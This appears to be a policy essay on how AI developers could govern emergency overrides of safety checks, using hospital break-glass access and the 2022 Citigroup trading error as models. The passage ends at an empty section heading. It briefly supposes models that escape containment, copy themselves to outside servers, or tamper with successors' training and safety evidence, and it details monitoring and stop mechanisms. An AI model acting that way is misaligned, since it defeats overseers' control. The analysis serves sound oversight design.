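# Governing emergency overrides of safety checks in AI development

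## Emergency overrides and the checks they set aside

An emergency override is an authorised decision to go ahead without passing a safety check, because someone judges that waiting would be worse. Hospital staff make such decisions routinely. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman, and the doctor on duty needs to know what medicines she takes and what she is allergic to. The hospital's record system opens a chart only to staff listed as treating that patient, and this doctor is not on the list. The patient cannot give permission, and an administrator might take an hour to add the doctor. So the doctor clicks an emergency button, re-enters a password, types a reason and reads the chart.

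Developers of advanced AI models now face the same kind of decision. They test models for dangerous abilities and require approvals before staff may continue training a model, use it in-house or release it. A check is any test, approval or automatic stop that work must clear before it continues. Sometimes somebody wants to proceed even though a check is unfinished or the model has failed it.

### The break-glass bargain

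Hospitals call a doctor's emergency override break-glass access. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, trace the name to the glass that a person breaks to pull a fire alarm. The user gets access immediately, but the system records it and someone reviews it later. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 design for a card that patients carry, also requires the clinician to give a justification, with automatic logging and a later review.

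In the version the American Medical Association described in 2025, the user completes extra authentication and enters a specific reason before the chart opens, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a technical standard for record software, lists what the log must hold, including the event, the time, the network address and the rationale. It requires the user's identity only "if known", which is a gap because the scheme depends on holding someone accountable for the access later.

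The argument for letting a doctor override access controls on a patient's record in an emergency is that delay can harm the patient. Muslim and Grégoire (2026) start from this argument in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, but they want emergency access limited to the parts of the record relevant to the patient's condition, with accountability afterwards. Such limits matter because, as Stark and colleagues note, a break-glass route lets every employee with emergency training read confidential data, whether or not there is a medical reason.

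US law requires hospitals to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic patient information during an emergency, and to use them as needed. The requirement is part of the security rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which also applies to other "covered entities" and the business associates that handle patient data for them. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* marks the emergency procedures "required", so hospitals cannot opt out of them. It marks encryption only "addressable", which means that an organisation may document why encryption is unreasonable in its setting and adopt a reasonable equivalent.

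The definition of an emergency is less settled. In a 2021 newsletter, HHS, the federal health department that enforces the rule, tied it to times when normal access to records is unavailable or severely limited, as in a power failure. *Emergency access* (2024), the federal guide for certifying health-record software, also includes ordinary care in which timely access becomes critical, and it leaves the definition to other laws, hospital policy and the standard of care. Both documents call for advance arrangements and keep some access controls in force during an emergency. The certification guide also calls for limiting emergency access to an identified set of users and recording it so that it can be audited.

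HIPAA requires a procedure for emergency access but doesn't specify its form, so break-glass software is one way to comply. The text dates from 2003 and will remain in force for some time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reported that HHS had moved its planned final amendments to the security rule from May 2026 to July 2027, a date the law firm called aspirational.

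### The checks in an AI developer's pipeline

An AI developer has many more checks than a record system, and they protect different things. Companies describe many of these checks in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do at each level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are examples. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which matches its practices to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment, followed by incident response. A more detailed list of checks begins with the training run.

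Much of the recent concern is about reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model at this stage may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training. A check on the training run protects the developer's systems and everyone else's from such a model. Without the check, a capable model may get tools and a path to the internet before anyone has tested the barriers around it.

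OpenAI held back training for this reason after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI had learned that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to validate the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's stated aspiration is for that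 documentation to become a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

In a **dangerous-capability evaluation**, staff measure whether the model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The result decides which later rules apply. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If staff had skipped the evaluation, Astra could have stayed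 under the rules for a weaker model without anyone overriding the stricter safeguards, because staff would not have known that those safeguards applied.

**Safeguard testing.** Once a model looks dangerous, someone has to test whether its safeguards work. Anthropic lists classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's responses, red-teaming (attacks that a company commissions on its own defences), and rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced a separate Safeguards Report so that evidence about whether safeguards work does not get lost among evidence about the model's capabilities. A developer that skips this stage does not know how well its safeguards work, and attackers become the first to test them seriously.

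**Approval for internal deployment** covers use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, before or without a public release. Internal use can be dangerous even though no customer is involved, because models inside an AI company may write its code and help build and test the next model. Anthropic warns that such a system could manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence about their safety. Skipping this approval can therefore make checks done months later unreliable. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them.

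Outside scrutiny of internal deployments tends to come late. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic also reviews whether its decisions to begin internal deployments between reports still appear reasonable.

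**Approval for release** protects the public. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A company that releases a model too early can withdraw it from its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already learned or done with it. If it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the model either.

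**Changes to a live system.** After release, staff can still change the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, or the settings of the filters around it. These changes need no new training and can reach every user within minutes. Review by a second person and a short round of tests protect users from careless edits. They also protect the earlier approval, which covered the model with its filters at a particular strength. If staff weaken the filters, the system in use is no longer the one that was approved.

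Anthropic commits in general terms either to keep the protections its Risk Reports describe or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It adds that it should make a strong attempt to keep *ongoing* changes, which it expressly distinguishes from temporary ones, from significantly raising risk. An emergency override is usually temporary, so under this wording the reporting duty is the main constraint on it.

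**Automatic stops.** The remaining checks act on a model while it runs. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing triggers an urgent alert to safety, security and research staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for tracking and stopping research workloads, then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Staff would override such a stop by clearing an alert without evidence that it is false, or by keeping a job running after the signal to halt it. By then the danger may already be under way, and few other protections remain.

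Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down, whereas hospital emergency procedures keep records reachable when the power fails. Each default suits its setting, because a doctor without a chart may harm a patient, while a training job that halts for no reason usually wastes time and money. An AI developer that copies break-glass access from hospitals without accounting for this difference will make its checks too easy to bypass.

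### Fixes, exceptions and bypasses

People use "override" loosely for three different acts. Each leaves a check with no pass recorded, so the log alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

An **emergency fix** is a change that is meant to reduce an existing danger and is put into use before the usual tests are finished. Suppose staff discover on a Saturday night that a certain phrasing makes a public chatbot give instructions for a poison. An engineer writes a filter that blocks it. Testing how many harmless questions the filter also blocks would take two days, so the duty manager agrees to switch it on immediately.

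An **exception to proceed** is permission to train, use or release a model despite a missing, unfinished or failed check. For example, if a new model is due out on Tuesday but the safeguard tests need another week, the executive in charge might allow a release to fifty selected customers, with closer monitoring until the results arrive. The small group and the monitoring are substitute safeguards, which are temporary protections used in place of the missing check.

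A **bypass** is a way of getting past a check without using the authorised route. Suppose a researcher who is tired of waiting for an evaluation slot registers a new model as a minor update to an old one, so that the system doesn't require an evaluation. This is a bypass even if the researcher is right that the model is harmless, because nobody with authority weighed the risk.

Delaying a fix can do more harm than delaying an exception. People can go on getting the poison recipe while the filter is tested, whereas testing the new model sets the company back a week. The case for moving quickly is therefore stronger for a fix, which gives people who want an exception a reason to call it a fix.

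The distinction is not always clear. A team might argue, perhaps correctly, that its untested model is safer than the one it replaces, but a new model also brings new abilities, which a filter does not. If a change does anything besides reduce the known danger, the extra part needs the same permission as any other exception.

There is also a serious argument that delay by a careful company can leave the world less safe. In Anthropic's version, if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace. But a company can say this about almost any delay. When such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to move forward, Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible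 Scaling Officer.

### Controls before and after the act

Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop an act before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. HIPAA's technical rules, as published in the eCFR, include both: access control keeps unauthorised people out of patient records, and audit controls record and examine activity in the systems that hold them. Break-glass access relaxes the preventive control and relies on the detective one.

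That trade is tolerable in a hospital for two reasons. First, the log can identify a person, provided that staff do not share usernames, which HHS warns removes accountability from individual users. Second, although the hospital cannot make a snooping employee forget a diagnosis, it can discipline the employee, and other staff will hear about it.

With AI models, whether detection can replace a preventive control depends far more on speed. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. Even if both targets are met, about an hour could pass before anyone stops the model. That may be soon enough to catch a model cheating on a test, but it could be far too late for one that is copying itself to an outside server, so the preventive control has to stay in that case. Detection also adds computing overhead,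 which OpenAI put at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the computing spent on running models) that it monitors.

Separation of duties protects in a different way, by dividing a sensitive act so that no one person can request, approve, carry out and review it. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and the trust then receive it along with the internal criticism. The doctor with the unconscious patient, by contrast, requests, approves and carries out the override within a few seconds, and somebody else only reviews it. If that review is late or careless, the separation is lost. The same is true at any AI developer that lets one engineer act alone at night.

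### Why hospitals and finance are the comparison

AI developers have little history of their own to learn from. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023 and was on the ninth by July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its framework would also have to change. Much of what outsiders know about pauses and exceptions at these companies comes from the companies themselves.

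Hospitals and financial firms have used overrides for much longer than AI developers, under regulators who investigate failures and publish their findings. British regulators did so after a Citigroup trader clicked past warnings in 2022 and sent a far larger order to market than intended. Hospital access logs also let researchers count suspicious entries, so they don't have to rely only on anecdotes about misuse.

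Rates and thresholds from hospitals' break-glass access will not transfer to AI development. A break-glass access usually exposes one patient's chart, and a large hospital will see enough of them to learn what normal use looks like. An AI developer may grant only a handful of exceptions a year, each affecting millions of users or the training of the next model. Knowledge of how people behave around a check they can set aside should transfer better.

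## Deciding which checks can be overridden

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order software built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. It also produced hundreds of warnings, which the trader overrode. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

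Two British regulators investigated the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees whether large firms are sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through each of the bank's checks. The trader had the authority to click past most of them, so this was an override rather than a bypass, although there was no emergency.

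### How the order got through

The trader did look at the size of the order. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, using the previous day's closing price. That morning the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader checked only this one.

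At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 alerts. By the PRA's count, 65 of them were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. One button cancelled the whole basket and the other read "Override soft warnings". The trader clicked the override button without scrolling down.

The hard blocks applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. According to the FCA, they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. (There were more hard-block alerts than blocked orders, presumably because some orders broke both limits.) They did not stop the other 291 orders. No hard block covered the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013 and had it set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order.

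London did have a $100 million soft block on the basket's total value. Without price data, it displayed only a message that the total could not be found, which the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

The regulators give different figures for how much got through because they measure at different points. The PRA uses $196 billion, the amount that left the order-entry system. The FCA (2024) uses $189 billion in its press release, the amount that reached the trading algorithm after the next system rejected seven more orders.

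Staff who monitored trades in real time should have caught the error at this stage. The team responsible for these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was busy calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later.

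The automatic controls did better, with four of them suspending 242 orders worth $163 billion once trading began. By luck, the algorithm also sold in small pieces spread over the day, so only a tiny fraction of the total reached the exchanges in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. Even so, one European index fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, whose case covered four years of weak controls, fined it £33.9 million.

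### Hard blocks, soft blocks and ceilings

The FCA defines a hard block as a limit that individual traders cannot override. Under this definition, someone else could still lift it, and European trading rules let a firm resubmit a blocked order if a designated person authorises it. An absolute ceiling is stricter because nobody can lift it through the emergency route. The company can change it only by revising its policy in the ordinary way.

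A ceiling can be useful even when it is far above the size of normal orders. New York's $4 billion limit was about 70 times the sale the London trader intended, so it would seldom have blocked a genuine order, but the mistaken basket was more than 100 times the limit. The limit would not have stopped a $3 billion mistake, so a firm also needs a lower one that a second person can lift when the order is genuine.

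A hard block can also be overridden by changing its settings. The PRA found that traders in Citigroup's equity derivatives business had changed a maximum-size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that company policy required. The traders did not know they needed approval. Similarly, if an AI engineer can raise the score at which a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the test is a soft block, even if the company calls it a hard one.

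Some of Citigroup's limits had gaps or were out of date. A hard block stopped any order above 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume if the order went straight to an exchange, but not if it went through the algorithm. The FCA found that such a block on the algorithm's orders would have stopped the entire basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the trade. An AI developer would leave a gap like the first one if it tested the safeguards on its public chatbot but not on the version of the same model that it sells to programmers.

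Another choice is what a check should do when it has no data, as happened when the price feed failed. In that case, Citigroup's soft block on total value let the order continue. A check against a catastrophe should treat a missing result as a failure, just as model output halts if OpenAI's Control Room goes down.

Citigroup's system also cancelled the orders that broke hard limits and sent the rest on. That was a mistake in itself. No order in a $58 million basket can be worth $2 billion, so each of those alerts was strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. When one part of a submission fails a hard check, the system should hold all of it until someone finds out why. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it finds dangerous biology answers in one product and ships the model in its other products without finding out why.

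### Keeping grave warnings apart from trivial ones

The 65 hard-block messages might have alerted the trader if they had not been listed with more than 600 soft ones. Traders had good reason to ignore that list. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told the bank that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that traders may have learned over time to dismiss the screen. Citigroup's own auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of certain soft blocks in the order system were appropriate.

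Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96 per cent of alerts. Sorting alerts by severity appears to help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One varied how it displayed alerts by severity, with hard stops for the worst, and the other did not. Clinicians complied with all of the most severe alerts at the first centre and with 34 per cent of them at the second.

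A hard stop guarantees 100 per cent compliance, so the result for moderately severe alerts is more informative. Clinicians could override those alerts, but complied with 29 per cent of them at the centre that sorted its alerts and 10 per cent at the other. The researchers did not assign clinicians to the two systems at random, so other differences between the centres may explain part of the gap.

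An alert can be labelled severe and still not be worth obeying. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2 per cent of the cases they examined, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. If the hospital had turned all these alerts into hard blocks, it would have delayed a great deal of proper treatment.

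Penn Medicine described a randomised trial that tested this trade-off with nearly 2,000 clinicians. Some clinicians faced a "nearly hard stop" when they ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely when a patient takes both. They could override it only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. They dropped the order after 57.2 per cent of alerts, against 13.5 per cent in the control group, where the hospitals' usual pharmacist intervention applied. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug late, though none came to harm.

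This is a reason for AI developers to have a short list of hard blocks, each with a known rate of false alarms, and to keep them off the general dashboard. A release manager may see several hundred automated test results, most of them about formatting, speed or tone. If a failed bioweapons test appears among them and one button accepts all remaining warnings, the manager may well accept the failure along with the rest.

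### Four tests for an AI check

Four questions help to decide how hard a check should be to override. Can the company undo the act if it was a mistake? How bad is the worst plausible outcome? What would be lost by delaying? And who would bear the harm?

If an act is irreversible and its worst outcome is catastrophic, the company should not allow any emergency override. Whether a fast route is worth building depends on how much harm a delay would do. How far to trust the person requesting an override depends partly on who would be harmed by a mistake. The doctor in the emergency room is trying to help the same patient whom a mistake would hurt. But an AI company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, while strangers bear most of the harm if the model helps someone attack them.

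A developer has much more control over a limited hosted release than over a release of the model's weights. With a hosted release, the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can admit only fifty customers, watch what they do and shut off access on the second day. Being able to stop partway resembles the slow selling that gave the Citigroup trader time to cancel. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it where the developer cannot see. The developer can then no longer offer closer monitoring or a smaller group of users as a substitute safeguard. A missing safeguard test might therefore be tolerable for a small hosted release but still rule out publishing the same model's weights.

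Applied to eight checks on a model that may have dangerous capabilities, the tests give roughly the following result.

| Check | Can the company undo the act? | Worst plausible outcome | Cost of delay | Who bears the harm | Kind of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment test before a training run | No, if the model gets out | An untested model attacks outside systems | Idle computers, a later launch | Developer and outsiders | Absolute ceiling |
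| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Partly | Staff apply safeguards meant for a weaker model | Days or weeks of work | Mainly the public | Hard |
| Approval for internal deployment | Partly | The model tampers with its successors or their safety evidence | Slower research | Developer first, then the public | Hard |
| Safeguard tests before a limited hosted release | Mostly | A customer obtains dangerous help | A later launch | Customers and the public | Hard, but another person may lift it if substitute safeguards are in place |
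| Safeguard tests before releasing weights | No | Anyone can use the dangerous abilities, permanently | A later launch | The public | Absolute ceiling |
| Full tests before tightening a live filter | Yes, within minutes | The filter blocks harmless or urgent requests | A known danger continues | Users | Soft |
| Second-person review before loosening a live filter | The setting, but not the answers already given | Dangerous answers reach many users | Harmless requests stay blocked | The public | Hard |
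| Automatic stop after a suspected breach | No, if the breach is real | The model keeps operating outside its boundary | Lost training time | Developer and outsiders | Absolute ceiling until staff show that the alarm is false |

The two filter rows have different answers even though they concern the same software. Tightening a filter too far mostly annoys people, and staff can reverse it quickly, but loosening it can release information that nobody can take back. A single rule for all "configuration changes" will therefore be wrong for one of the two.

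Several of the other entries depend on the model. A developer can reasonably treat the capability evaluation as a soft block for a small model that is plainly weaker than one it has already tested. It would need evidence that the model is weaker, such as the amount of computing used in training and scores on quick tests. Someone other than the engineer who wants to skip the evaluation should decide whether the model counts as small.

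Absolute ceilings should have no exception for unforeseen emergencies. Anyone who could argue convincingly that a case was unforeseen could use the exception, and under time pressure a bad argument is hard to tell from a good one. Nobody can foresee every emergency, so a ceiling will sooner or later forbid something that the company ought to do, which is why the list of ceilings should be short. For the checks marked as ceilings in the table, refusing a justified override usually wastes time and money, which is less serious than the permanent damage that an unjustified one could cause.

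A developer that sets its own ceilings can also remove them. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy came close to setting an absolute ceiling, because it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025 Anthropic also promised substitute safeguards if it could not implement the required ones immediately. It would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. A published revision is at least slower than an emergency override and easier for outsiders to see.

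### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show whether a request is even in the right range. Suppose that waiting for a test would cost a developer $20 million, and that the harm the test guards against would cost $5 billion. (Both figures are invented.) Let *p* be the added probability of harm, meaning the probability if the company goes ahead now minus the probability if it waits for the result. Going ahead adds an expected loss of *p* × $5 billion and saves $20 million. It pays only if

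*p* < $20 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

So the executive who says the model is "probably fine" is far from justifying skipping the test. Even 99 per cent confidence that skipping it adds no harm would not be enough.

The added probability depends on how good the test is. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that an untested release would lead to the harm, and the test would catch half of the dangerous cases in time to prevent it. Skipping the test then adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, which is above the break-even point. If the test would catch only a tenth of the cases, skipping it adds 0.1 percentage points, which is below the break-even point, so the calculation supports going ahead. The problem with this result is that the worst tests become the easiest to skip. A developer in that position needs a better test, and the 0.9 per cent risk that would remain even after running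 the current one may be a reason not to release the model at all.

Limiting the release changes the calculation more than refining the probability estimate would. Suppose that admitting only fifty customers recovers just $5 million of the cost of delay but limits the worst outcome to $100 million. The break-even probability rises to 5 per cent. Publishing the weights lowers it, because nobody can then withdraw the model. If the worst outcome grows to $500 billion as a result, the break-even probability is only 0.004 per cent, even with the full $20 million saving.

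The arithmetic leaves out, among other things, who pays. If the developer would have to cover only $500 million of the $5 billion, its own break-even point is 4 per cent, ten times the break-even point for the public. An honest executive using the company's accounts could therefore approve a release that is a bad bet for the public.

Nobody can measure a probability of 0.4 per cent for an event that has never happened. If one expert puts the added risk at 0.05 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the equally weighted average is just over 1 per cent and the company should wait. The person making the request will naturally quote the lower estimate. That person may also supply the cost of delay, and doubling it to $40 million doubles the risk allowed under the formula.

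Small risks also add up. Fifty exceptions, each with an independent 0.4 per cent chance of causing the harm, give about an 18 per cent chance that it happens at least once, even though each request looked tolerable alone. Putting a dollar figure on the harm also implies that enough revenue could offset deaths or the permanent loss of control over a dangerous model, which many people would reject. The calculation is most useful for turning down weak requests. A request that passes still has to satisfy the other tests, and no result should justify exceeding an absolute ceiling.

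### What counts as an emergency

In hospitals, a safety check that blocks treatment can kill a patient. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review medication orders, but it accepts an exception when waiting for the review could harm the patient. Its *Medication Dispensing* does not allow hospitals to use this exception as a blanket exemption for selected drugs. The commission also expects hospitals to check that staff use the exception only in urgent situations.

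Many hospitals keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets and decide in advance which ones a nurse can take by override, before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Kowiatek, Weber and Skledar (2006), in *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices*, described how an expert panel revised the list of override drugs. The choice of drugs matters because a mistake with some of them can kill. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* drew lessons about dispensing cabinets from a fatal error with a neuromuscular blocker, which paralyses the muscles.

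An AI developer could borrow both parts by listing, in calm conditions, the checks that have an emergency route and setting a condition that each case must meet. A workable condition is that people will probably suffer serious harm before the check can finish, and that going ahead would prevent that harm. The check must also be the cause of the delay. If a pharmacist can review an order while the nurse is still preparing the dose, an override gains nothing. Skipping a two-day safety test also gains nothing if the customer's contract will take three days to sign.

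A launch date does not meet this condition. Missing one can be expensive, including for people whose bonuses or funding depend on it. But the company chose the date, knew roughly how long the tests would take and can move the date. If executives still want to release the model before the tests are finished, they are asking for a commercial exception. They should call it that and request it through the ordinary approval process, with time for someone to argue against it.

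A rival's release is a harder case because the pressure is only partly commercial. A company may also argue that customers will otherwise turn to a less careful competitor's model, and some safety frameworks have clauses about rivals' releases. But this argument does not justify skipping a test, because the company cannot know that its own model is safer until it has finished testing it. A rival's launch also rarely creates a danger that releasing an untested model would remove within days.

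The best case for a wider definition involves a tool that defenders need. Suppose criminals are exploiting an unknown flaw in software used by hundreds of hospitals. An AI developer has a new model that can find and repair such flaws, but its safeguard tests will take another week. Delay would hurt patients, much as it does in the emergency room. If a week of attacks would cause $300 million of damage and the feared harm from early release is still $5 billion, the break-even probability rises from 0.4 to 6 per cent. A rule that covered only dangers created by the company's own products would wrongly forbid the release.

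That is a strong argument for using the model to help hospitals' defenders, but a much weaker one for releasing it, because a model that can find flaws in order to repair them can usually find them for an attacker too. The developer's staff could run the model on the affected software inside a contained system and send the repairs to the hospitals, so no outsider would need access. If that proved too slow, the developer could give a few vetted security teams access for a week and monitor every session.

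Almost any model with cyber skills is useful to defenders in some way, so that claim alone can't justify an override. The team requesting one should name the attack under way, the people who will use the model against it and the date their access ends, because these details distinguish an emergency from an ordinary product launch.

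## Deciding who may request and who must approve

A team should not approve its own override, even in a real emergency, because the people who most want to go ahead are badly placed to see why they should not. RTS 6, an EU regulation that Britain kept when it left, has had a rule on this for trading firms since 2018. The rule applies when a firm's own automatic limits have blocked an order that the firm still wants to send.

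### The trading rule, clause by clause

The rule is paragraph 6 of Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*. Earlier paragraphs require firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Paragraph 6 requires procedures for blocked orders that "the investment firm nevertheless wishes to submit". The wish to submit must be the firm's, so a trader's insistence is not enough.

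The firm may use these procedures only for "a specific trade". It cannot lift the limit for the whole desk for the rest of the day because one order was blocked. An AI developer could copy this by tying each permission to one version of a model, one use and one group of users. Permission to let fifty customers try a model in March would then not cover a retrained version finished in April.

The exception must also be temporary. If it covers a single order, the limit automatically applies again to the next one. By contrast, Citigroup's loosened threshold for suspending trading stayed in force until somebody reviewed it.

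The article requires circumstances to be "exceptional" but does not define the term. A pension fund's sale of an unusually large holding might qualify. But a firm that resubmits ten blocked orders a day could call each one exceptional, and only a count of those orders would show that its limits were too tight or its staff too willing to override them.

Finally, the risk management function must verify the resubmission and a designated individual must authorise it. The article doesn't specify what verification involves, but a sensible version would have a risk officer check independently that the order is genuine and the numbers are right. That check would have caught the trader's typing mistake in the Citigroup basket. The designated individual then takes responsibility for the decision. Since the firm chooses this person, a trader can't keep asking colleagues until one agrees.

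The article is less strict about restarting a system. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the trading system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on, and no separate verification is required. Neither paragraph requires the designated person to work outside the trading desk, so risk management may provide the only outside check when an order is blocked.

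ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has since issued more detailed guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing draws on a 2024 review with national regulators, prompted by the Nordic "flash crash" that Citigroup's mistaken order set off in May 2022. Most firms had built the required limits into their trading and risk management, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust".

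The briefing isn't binding, but supervisors can use it in inspections. ESMA expects traders not to override a hard block, alone or with someone else's consent, unless staff have first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Traders also should not split a blocked order into smaller ones that fit under the limit. ESMA also expects firms to have written procedures for resubmitting blocked orders.

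If a limit is wrong, the firm should change it for everyone, and ESMA wants risk management and compliance staff involved when it does. The firm should let a single unusual order through without changing the limit if the limit is right, because raising it would also let through the next mistaken order of the same size. The same problem would arise if an AI developer lowered the pass mark on a bioweapons test so that one urgent model could pass.

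ESMA also explains what makes a risk controller independent. Its test covers staff who monitor algorithms in real time, but it would also suit anyone who approves overrides. Controllers must not report to the trader or take part in the trader's work, and they need enough power and information to challenge the trader. The head of a trading desk fails this test because they manage the desk's traders, and an IT department fails because it lacks the power to challenge them.

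### Emergency accounts in finance departments

Finance departments often approve people for emergency access in advance instead of approving each use. Their software normally separates incompatible powers, so the clerk who adds a supplier cannot also pay it. But if the payroll run fails the night before payday, a technician may need to change live records that are normally off limits. Many companies keep a "firefighter" account with wide powers for such cases, and approved staff can borrow it for a short time.

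In SAP, a widely used business system, each firefighter account has an owner and a controller. The owner decides which staff may use the account and until what date. A staff member who needs the account enters a reason and describes the planned work, then gets sole use of it. The software logs the transactions and sends the log to the controller, who checks whether the work matched the stated reason.

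This arrangement resembles break-glass access in hospitals because nobody approves each use while it is happening. It is acceptable for a payroll repair because accountants can usually reverse a wrong entry the next morning. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for an on-call engineer who needs to tighten a filter at two in the morning, but not for one who wants to publish a model's weights. The company also has to assign the roles of account owner, user and controller to different people. If a finance manager owns the account, borrows it and reviews the log, one employee has unlimited access and nobody else checks how it is used.

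Nobody knows how often people abuse powers like these, but the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studies frauds that people commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a summary that ACFE's Mexican chapter distributes, attributes more than half of such frauds to missing or overridden internal controls. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* adds cases in which managers had failed to review the work, for a total of 70 per cent. Both totals combine missing controls with overridden ones. In the 2024 edition of the ACFE study, overrides alone accounted for about a fifth of cases.

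All of these cases involve fraud, so they can't show what share of overrides is dishonest. They are more useful for judging the value of a second reviewer. Organisations with management review had a median loss 55 per cent lower than those without it, although well-run organisations probably differ in other ways too. A second person offers no protection against a group that acts together. Frauds with three or more culprits caused a median loss of $324,000, against $55,000 for a lone culprit. At an AI developer, theft is a smaller worry than colleagues who have the same reasons to approve an override because they share a launch date and a bonus.

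### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

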